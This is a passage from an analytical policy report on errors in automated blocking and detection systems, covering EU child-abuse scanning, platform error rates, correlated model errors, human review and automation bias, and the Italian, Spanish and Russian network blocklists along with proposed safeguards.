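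The police thus received about 99,000 reports in 2024 that did not concern a crime in Germany, some 270 a day. The total mixes hash matches, classifier flags and user reports, and a picture can be reportable in the United States but legal in Germany. Sweden likewise told the Commission that not all the reports it received concerned crimes under Swedish law. Critics therefore go too far when they treat the figure as a false positive rate, as does Meister in calling these reports false alarms. The 52% is better understood as the precision of the whole chain, from the platform to the police. It makes little difference to the people reported which step failed, since their data has reached a foreign organisation and then the police.

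The platforms' own figures are much better, partly because of how they calculate them. Meta reported an error rate of 0.32% for 2023 and 0.12% for 2024. It divides the number of items it restored by the number it acted on, which in 2023 were about 11,600 and 3.6 million. As with YouTube's copyright disputes, an error counts only if the user appealed and won. Users appealed decisions on about 254,500 items that year, and Meta granted fewer than 5% of the appeals. Most flags could have been right, or the appeals procedure could rarely find mistakes. The Commission declined to draw a conclusion because firms had not explained why they restored items.

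### A photograph for the doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers. Two days later Google closed his account, and he lost his email, contacts, stored photos and phone number. Kashmir Hill reported the case in *The New York Times* in August 2022, identifying him only by his first name, Mark.

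A classifier had flagged the pictures, which were new and so not in any database. Google reported Mark to NCMEC, and the San Francisco police obtained warrants for his Google data. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but could not reach Mark because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark sent Google the police report and asked again for his account, but Google refused. Hill also described a father in Houston who had much the same experience.

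No law required Google to scan Mark's photos. The company chose to, and its duty to report began only once it believed it had found something illegal. Google has people review what its software flags, and it stood by the result even after the police had cleared him. In the error rates it reports to the Commission, Google counts a flag as wrong only when its own reviewers reject it, so Mark's photos would count as a correct detection.

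In the EU, Google received 297 appeals against account closures in 2023 and reopened 10 accounts. In 2024 it received 216 appeals and reopened 19 accounts. None of the five companies that reported to the Commission knew of a user who had gone to court over a wrong flag.

### The case for scanning

Automated detection may be the only way for the police to learn of child sexual abuse, because people who exchange images of it have no reason to report them and the child often can't. NCMEC received about 950,000 reports concerning the EU in 2024, containing 2.65 million images, videos and other files. Reports of grooming rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024. The Commission concludes that the police identified thousands of children in those three years and that firms took millions of files out of circulation, which spares victims from having the pictures shared again.

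The figures on child victims are hard to use because many governments did not separate cases that began with a scan from other cases. Germany's 19,344 children in 2024 include victims of abuse that had nothing to do with the internet. Austria counted only children identified through NCMEC reports, and found 6 in a year with 18,276 reports. Finland identified 1,045 children in online cases the same year, from fewer reports. Differences this large probably come from how countries count as much as from police work. The Commission calls its data "insufficient" to determine definitively whether the benefits justify the intrusion, but adds that nothing indicates the law is disproportionate. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament and one of the best-known opponents of scanning, objects in *Chat control evaluation report* to making a law permanent on that basis.

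Some claims made in support of scanning conflict with official figures. *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*, from the EPP Group, the largest in the European Parliament, estimates that up to 55,000 reports a day have been missed since the law lapsed in April. That is about 20 million a year, roughly as many as NCMEC received worldwide in 2024. Reports concerning the EU came to about 2,600 a day. Germany's BKA had warned of a drastic fall in reports, but in June it was still receiving more than 500 a day from NCMEC and could find no specific link between a slight decline and the end of the law.

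This gives opponents of scanning little support either, because the big firms had kept scanning. The effect of stopping is clearer at the messaging services, whose reports to NCMEC concerning the EU fell from about 1.0 million in 2022 to 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC attributes the fall partly to services that moved to end-to-end encryption and stopped scanning.

More reports help children only if the police can follow them up. In 2024, Danish police received 10,918 reports and opened 2,097 cases. Swedish police needed a national operation in 2023 to deal with low-priority reports going back to 2018. Irrelevant reports therefore take police time away from children in danger, as well as intruding on the people reported.

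### What a model adds, and what it takes away

Offenders now use generative AI to make new abuse images and to alter existing ones, and a new image has no fingerprint in any database. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. As the share of new material grows, hash matching can find less of it, so platforms will rely more on classifiers and larger models.

A capable model could in principle read the messages around a picture, which neither a fingerprint nor a simple classifier can do. In Mark's case, these included a request from a nurse. Such a model could also recognize that a caption condemns the terrorist footage above it, or that a quotation is part of a film review.

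If a file matches a fingerprint, its owner can, at least in theory, have someone compare it with the entry, and deleting a bad entry stops every copy from being flagged. A machine-learning model has no such entry to examine, and the same problem would arise if Russia's traffic filters moved to machine learning. A model can write out reasons for its decision, but Huyut found in a test on sanctions alerts that the reasons don't always fit the decision.

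Offenders who know about a detection system also try to make their material look innocent to it, while a parent with a sick child does not know there is anything to avoid. In 2024, 87 of every 100 flags on Yubo were right and 13 were wrong. If half the groomers there learned to evade the software, about 43 correct flags would remain alongside the same 13 wrong ones, and precision would fall from 87% to 77% without any change to the software.

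### One model, many firms

Platforms that share a detection system can all make the same errors. If five platforms each wrongly flag 1% of lawful photos and their errors are independent, the chance that all five flag a particular lawful photo is one in ten billion. If all five use the same model with the same settings, the chance is 1%. The total number of wrong flags is the same in both cases, but with a shared model they affect the same people on every platform, and those people cannot avoid them by switching to another.

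Platforms already share detection tools. PhotoDNA has been in use for over 15 years, Thorn and Google offer their classifiers to other firms, and the chat service Discord has made its detection software public. Shared tools and fingerprint databases risk spreading errors among the firms that use them, as shared sanctions data does.

Two studies examined whether different models make the same errors. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. They found more inputs that every available system got wrong than independent errors would explain, and improving a single system rarely reduced the number. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions,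 two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found that the models' decisions fell between uniform and unrelated. A person rejected by one model often has some chance of being accepted by another.

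These studies support a weaker version of the claim. Firms that use the same model and settings will make the same mistakes almost by definition, and firms that use different models will share some mistakes. None of the three studies tested the detection of illegal content. Errors there could well be more correlated, because few organisations may lawfully hold abuse images, so developers have few sources of training data.

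### When the law requires a person to decide

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

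Closing someone's account for child abuse and reporting them to the police would very probably qualify as significant, while taking down one holiday video probably would not. The article does not cover many network-blocking errors, because a router that drops traffic to a hotel's website does not make a decision about a person from that person's data. A separate EU directive applies a similar rule to police forces.

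According to guidelines that the European data protection authorities endorsed, token review is not enough, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. In the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A platform that suspends every account above a certain score may also be making automated decisions, even if an employee carries out each suspension.

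Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build a high-risk AI system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article covers only the uses that the act classes as high-risk, such as credit scoring, recruitment and some police work, and content moderation is not among them. The duty was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it, to December 2027 at the latest.

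Platforms are therefore subject mainly to narrower rules. The terrorist content regulation requires safeguards, in particular human oversight and verification, when a service uses technical tools. The EU's temporary rules on child abuse material also require human oversight, and so does the Digital Services Act when platforms handle user complaints.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

The Commission's figures show that reviewers reject some wrong flags, with Yubo's moderators rejecting 13% of all flags. The figures don't measure how many wrong flags reviewers accepted, because nobody checked the reviewers' decisions against a known right answer.

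In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced group assessed about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%. Content moderators usually have less training and less time per image than radiologists, although their task is often easier.

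Reviewers have a harder time catching errors when they are rare. Google's reviewers rejected 10 of 1,834 hash matches in 2024, or about one in 183, so a reviewer who accepted every match would be right more than 99% of the time. US law also gives companies a reason to accept matches, because it fines a company that knowingly fails to report child sexual abuse material and largely protects one that reports an innocent parent in good faith.

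*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect of them. Green argues that such rules can do harm by lending legitimacy to flawed systems. Mark's case is a small example, since a review took place and Google cited its reviewers when it defended the decision.

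## What the cases share, where they differ, and which safeguards correct errors

The person harmed by a wrong block is almost never the one who chose the blocklist entry. Most other features vary considerably between systems.

| System | Who classifies | Time allowed | Unit blocked | List public? | Entries expire? | Who pays for an error | Redress and its speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
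| Denmark, police DNS list | Police | None, resolvers fetched updates automatically | Domain name | No | Some stayed for years | Site owner | No formal procedure; the 2012 error lasted over three hours |
| Russia, register | State agencies and courts | A few days for the owner to remove the material | Page, domain, IP address or range | One lookup at a time | No | Site owner | Regulator or courts; Kharitonov won after seven years |
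| Russia, TSPU filters | Roskomnadzor | None | Site name, IP address or traffic pattern | No | Unknown | The service and its users | No formal procedure; a day for t.co, 40 days for Selectel |
| Italy, Piracy Shield | Rights holders | 30 minutes | Domain name or IP address | One lookup at a time | No, but AGCOM can release them after six months | Site owner | Complaint within 5 days, decision within 10 |
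| Spain, match-day blocks | LaLiga and Movistar | Match hours | IP address | No | Mostly when the match ends | Site owner | Courts only, so far without success |
| YouTube's Content ID | Rights holders, through reference files | At upload | One video | No, but the uploader learns of the claim | No | Uploader | Claimant has 30 days to answer a dispute |
| US sanctions | Treasury makes the list, banks match names | Before the payment leaves | Payment or account | Yes | No | Customer | Each bank separately, no common deadline |
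| Scanning for child abuse images | Clearing houses for known images, classifiers for new ones | None | File, often the whole account | No | No | Account holder | Appeal to the firm; Google reopened 19 accounts after 216 appeals in 2024 |

Rights holders choose the entries in Italy, in Spain and on YouTube, and they profit when a block works. Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith (2026) argue in *The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation*, written for the Brussels think tank CEPS, that rights holders call for blocks so readily because internet companies and users bear the cost. Only the sanctions lists are fully public, but that has done little for people who share a listed person's name, because their trouble starts when a bank compares its customers' names with the list.

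### Where the errors came from

Misclassification caused the errors involving Mark's medical photographs, the Internet Archive pages that French police called terrorist propaganda, the Google Drive ticket and the credit report on Ramirez. Overly broad rules caused those involving Cloudflare's addresses in Austria, Italy and Spain, Russia's million-address Google entry, the t.co pattern and the suspension of t.me. Old entries made up a third of the German list, and they also cost new tenants of addresses blocked in Italy their Italian visitors. Equipment is the hardest cause to confirm. The provider OBIT had to remove TSPU devices from its network in 2021, but nobody has established what caused the Russian bank outage. The Danish police error fits none of these groups, because an employee put files in the wrong folder.

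Classification is a minor source of error in network blocking. Address blocks account for 508 of the 510 lawful sites that Sommese and colleagues confirmed were blocked in Italy, and the rights holders may have been right about piracy at every one of those addresses. A better classifier would have spared few of the 510. Better classifiers could help a great deal on platforms and in banks, where most errors come from misjudging one item or one person.

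Limited capacity also pushes operators towards crude rules. According to *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025), analysing every connection closely takes too many resources, so censors tend to run quick checks on all traffic and closely analyse only what those checks flag. The t.co rule and Russia's first QUIC block look like quick checks with no closer analysis afterwards.

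Blocking by IP address can be precise. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) compared five IP blocklists with records of the domains at each address and concluded that the lists then in use caused only minimal collateral damage. Pirate streams are harder to block without such damage because so many of them sit behind shared delivery networks.

Visitors share addresses too. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) found that less than 2% of active addresses carry more than 40% of the traffic on IPv4, the older but still widespread internet addressing system. Some mobile operators put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address. A Russian company that follows the digital ministry's manual and refuses a blacklisted address could therefore turn away everyone who shares it.

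### Damage that ends and damage that stays

Spain's blocks end with the match while Italy's stay in place, but the total time that domains were blocked is closer than this difference suggests. On Telefónica's network, OONI counted 144 hours in which more than 400,000 domains were unreachable. That is at least 57.6 million domain-hours (one domain blocked for one hour) in about five months, or 11.5 million a month. In Italy, Sommese and colleagues found about 14,900 affected names, with an average block of 320 days. If that average holds for all of them, the total is about 114 million domain-hours in 16 months, or 7 million a month. The comparison is rough because both counts include pirate sites and dead domains, the Spanish count covers a single provider, and the Italian count leaves out the 40,000 sites behind one Cloudflare address.

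In Italy, few domains are affected, but each is unreachable for most of a year. The typical affected Spanish domain is unreachable for about five hours a week, which is much easier to bear but harder to diagnose, because the fault has usually gone by the time a technician looks on Monday. The Portuguese hosting firm could trace the problem to an address because the problem persisted.

Short blocks also add up. The 115 hours that Bustos reported for Olivier Maras's company are probably a running total rather than one long block, since most providers lift their blocks soon after matches end. Averaged over the weeks since the season began in August, that is roughly 12 hours a week.

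### A notice or a dead connection

ICANN's security committee, as quoted by TorrentFreak, warns that people can mistake an undisclosed DNS block for "a hosting outage, a misconfiguration, or a malicious attack". A site owner who makes any of these mistakes will look for help in the wrong place.

A block notice can help people correct errors. In the Danish error of 2012, the police page told Siminn's support staff whom to call, but the Portuguese firm had no such information. Movistar also shows its customers no notice. In November 2026 the blocks made Movistar's own support forum unreachable, reportedly even on its own network, according to Van der Sar in *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks*.

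When the authorities give no notice of a block, volunteers sometimes help. In Britain, the Open Rights Group runs Blocked.org.uk, where site owners can report overblocking and ask providers to lift a block. Cloudflare mentions hundreds of stories the group has collected, including those of charities and small businesses.

### Scope, granularity, efficacy and security

RFC 7754, by Barnes and colleagues, compares ways of blocking by four criteria. Scope is the set of users a block affects, granularity is how narrowly it hits the target, efficacy is how hard it is for the target to evade, and security is how much it harms the trust between a browser and a website. The document is labeled informational, not an internet standard, and it gives no formula for trading one criterion against another.

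Spain's match-day blocks do well on scope because they affect only customers of Spanish providers, who fall under a Spanish court's jurisdiction. They do very badly on granularity because the blocked addresses also host many unrelated sites. On efficacy, Barnes and colleagues note that a site can escape an address block by moving and changing a single DNS record. LaLiga responds by adding more addresses, and each shared address blocks more unrelated sites. Providers that drop the traffic don't undermine the security of encrypted connections, but Digi's equipment impersonates the website, which users can hardly distinguish from an attack.

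The suspension of t.me in July 2026 was too broad in scope, because the registry removed the name worldwide to comply with American sanctions. Barnes and colleagues point out that a block at a local resolver does less damage of this kind. Granularity was also poor, since Telegram lost all its short links over one channel. The suspension's efficacy was doubtful, because telegram.me still worked and presumably still led to the channel until Telegram deleted the channel. Security suffered least, because nobody intercepted any traffic, though global blocks may push people towards less secure parallel services.

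Earlier blocks also spilled across borders. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to cut off YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing false routes, which leaked and disrupted the site worldwide for about two hours. US authorities seized domains belonging to Rojadirecta, a Spanish site, because some of the servers that controlled them were in the United States. OONI lists rojadirectatv.global among LaLiga's intended targets in 2026, so at least the name was still in use after the seizure.

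In both cases a company closer to the content, Cloudflare or Telegram, could have acted more precisely. Barnes and colleagues consider the server itself the best place to disable a service. Marcus and colleagues would also start with the host and, if that fails, act at the point closest to the user. They concede that pirates prefer hosts in countries with lax enforcement.

The document covers only intentional blocking, not accidents caused by misconfiguration, so it excludes the Danish folder. None of the four criteria measures how long an error lasts.

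### Publishing the list and telling the owners

Publishing blocklists has the best record of any safeguard, mostly because outsiders worked to get errors corrected. German students got nearly all the outdated CUII blocks lifted by publishing the list. In Russia, removals from the blocklist also rose after press reports, which depend on someone being able to name the blocked sites.

Pirates would learn little from a public list that they can't learn by testing their own streams. A more serious worry is that people could use it as a directory of forbidden material. Barnes and colleagues cite research by Clayton, who showed that users could exploit one blocking system's behaviour to find illegal sites efficiently. That risk rules out publishing lists of child abuse material but is modest for football, though Sommese and colleagues still held back their verified copy of the Italian list to avoid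 becoming its main distributor. AGCOM could start by publishing the IP addresses, which give hosting companies the information they need and are of little use to a fan looking for a stream.

Notifying owners works where the operator knows who they are. YouTube knows its uploaders, who dispute millions of claims a year. A provider that blocks an address usually can't identify the owners behind it, but it can find the hosting company. If AGCOM had told Hetzner in February 2024 that it was blocking one of Hetzner's addresses, the company could have avoided assigning that address to the Portuguese firm. The host might also find the pirate. Some hosts would pass the warning on to the pirate, but by then the address is already useless in Italy.

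### Expiry and lists of protected addresses

Automatic expiry clears old entries even if no one notices them. It also settles when to unblock, which Barnes and colleagues describe as a difficult question. Sommese and colleagues see few complaints about collateral damage from France's sports blocks, which end after a set time, and think the time limit is probably the reason. The French regulator also checked entries before providers blocked them, so the time limit may not be the only reason.

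If blocks expire, renewing them is extra work, but the half of Italy's blocked addresses that had become inactive would not have needed renewal. A more serious limitation is that expiry doesn't help bystanders while a block is in force, or when it returns at the next match. Expiry also makes sense only for identifiers that change hands, such as addresses and domain names. The fingerprint of an abuse image should not expire, because the image stays illegal.

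Italy's narrow list of protected addresses failed to stop the Google Drive ticket. The EU's intellectual property office recommends a broader list that protects every address known to be used for shared hosting, which would have prevented most of the measured damage in Spain.

Pirates would then move to the protected addresses, if they are not there already. Barnes and colleagues likewise argue that approved lists in general attract the content they were meant to keep out. An exemption for shared addresses therefore probably needs to require the protected company to cut off pirates. Cloudflare has cut off a few pirate sites in France but refused to do so in Italy.

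### Trial runs and independent review

There is no public evidence that AGCOM, LaLiga or Roskomnadzor tests new blocklist entries on a copy of ordinary traffic before they take effect. The filtering test in Novosibirsk slowed live traffic, which a trial run should avoid.

The case for trial runs is indirect but strong. Comparing the t.co pattern with a list of popular domains would have shown immediately that it also covered microsoft.com. For an IP address, a trial run means searching for other sites that use it, which takes seconds and is therefore practical even during a live match. That search would have missed the Italian addresses that lawful sites began using later, and it can't find every site that shares an address, as the Austrian commission heard. A faulty test can also give false reassurance. Huyut's three language models passed a safety test on sanctions alerts only because of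 a programming error.

Independent review can come before or after a block, and review afterward has mostly been slow. The Austrian commission took a year to rule against IP blocks. In Spain, the security association RootedCON appealed to the Constitutional Court in May 2025, and on 27 November 2026 three judges declined to hear the appeal because they found it had no special constitutional significance. As Van der Sar points out, they did not rule on whether the blocks are lawful. The court also turned away Cloudflare's appeal, according to ADSLZone's *El Constitucional se pronuncia sobre los bloqueos de LaLiga* (2026). The blocks continued throughout those 18 months, and the European Court of Human Rights is now the main legal route left.

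Prior review works better when the reviewer checks individual entries. The Barcelona court approved a blocking scheme but left LaLiga to choose the later entries. The Danish police require two employees to approve each block, a form of prior review that takes little extra work but is not independent.

The volume of blocking in Italy seems low enough to allow some safeguards, although Marcus and colleagues think that blocking in near real time leaves no room for proper ones. Rights holders there added about 157 addresses a week. Software could approve blocks on addresses with no known neighbours and send the rest to a person. Nearly all the confirmed damage came from 131 addresses, about two for each week of the study. Reviewers would have to check more than those two, mostly during weekend matches, but a small team on duty could probably manage. The 3,000 addresses that LaLiga's president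 says Spain blocks every weekend would be harder to review.

### Penalties and compensation

There is little evidence yet of how platforms apply Germany's rule on excluding rights holders who repeatedly make false claims. A victim who asks a platform to remove an intimate image under the US Take It Down Act should not have to fear a fine for an honest mistake, so penalties are better suited to companies that file thousands of requests and can afford to check them.

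Marcus and colleagues want rights holders to help pay for blocking, in proportion to its scale, and to be liable for the damage that overblocking causes. Liability per site would fall most heavily on the requests that do the most harm. The single Squarespace address in OONI's Spanish data carried 18,592 domains. If a rights holder owed €50 in damages for each lawful site it blocked, it could owe up to €929,600 for blocking that address and nothing for blocking a server that hosted only pirate streams. That would give a league a reason to check which sites share an address before asking to block it.

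Compensation has worked poorly so far. Kharitonov waited more than seven years for his, and LaLiga says no claim has reached the courts in Spain. A fixed sum would spare small shops from having to provide expert evidence. It would also tempt people to set up empty websites on addresses shared by many sites and wait for a block, so payment would have to depend on some proof of real use. Providers also have a case for compensation, because Sommese and colleagues describe enforcing Italy's growing list as an uncompensated burden.

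### When a model makes the classification

Publication and expiry both need a stable list. A classifier decides on each item as it arrives, so a hosting company has no list to check for its own name. The closest substitute is to let outsiders test the system with items whose status they know, as Bechtold and colleagues tested Content ID. Protected addresses are easier to use with a classifier, since an operator can exempt a bank's server from blocking regardless of the score the model gives its traffic.

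Trial runs are the safeguard that carries over best from text patterns to trained models. An unchanged text pattern produces the same result for the same item, but retraining a model to fix one error can introduce others, so operators have to repeat the trial each time. The trial also has to use a realistic mix of items, because precision, the share of blocked items that are actually forbidden, depends on how rare forbidden items are.

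Penalties for wrongful requests can't apply when nobody files a request, so the law would have to hold the operator or the model's developer responsible. Compensation requires only proof that the block happened and that the item was lawful, not a list or a reason for the block.

Review depends on a person being able to judge the item afresh. A reviewer can judge Mark's photographs, a film clip or a customer's date of birth without knowing why the model flagged them. Requiring human review therefore makes sense for platforms and banks, even if reviewers often defer to the model. But a reviewer cannot tell by looking at an encrypted connection whether it belonged to a forbidden VPN, and has only the model's stated reasons to go on. In Huyut's test, one model's reasons often contradicted its decision. Kadi won because EU judges could check the stated reasons against the evidence, which they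 could not have done with only a score.

Models could also do some of the checking. Sommese and colleagues, who had to sort lawful sites from pirate ones by hand, propose better automatic classification as a next step. Before each block, a model could sort the known sites at an address and give a human reviewer a list of the lawful ones, well within Italy's 30-minute deadline. It would still miss sites that appear in no public record, and their owners would still need to be notified and have someone to complain to.
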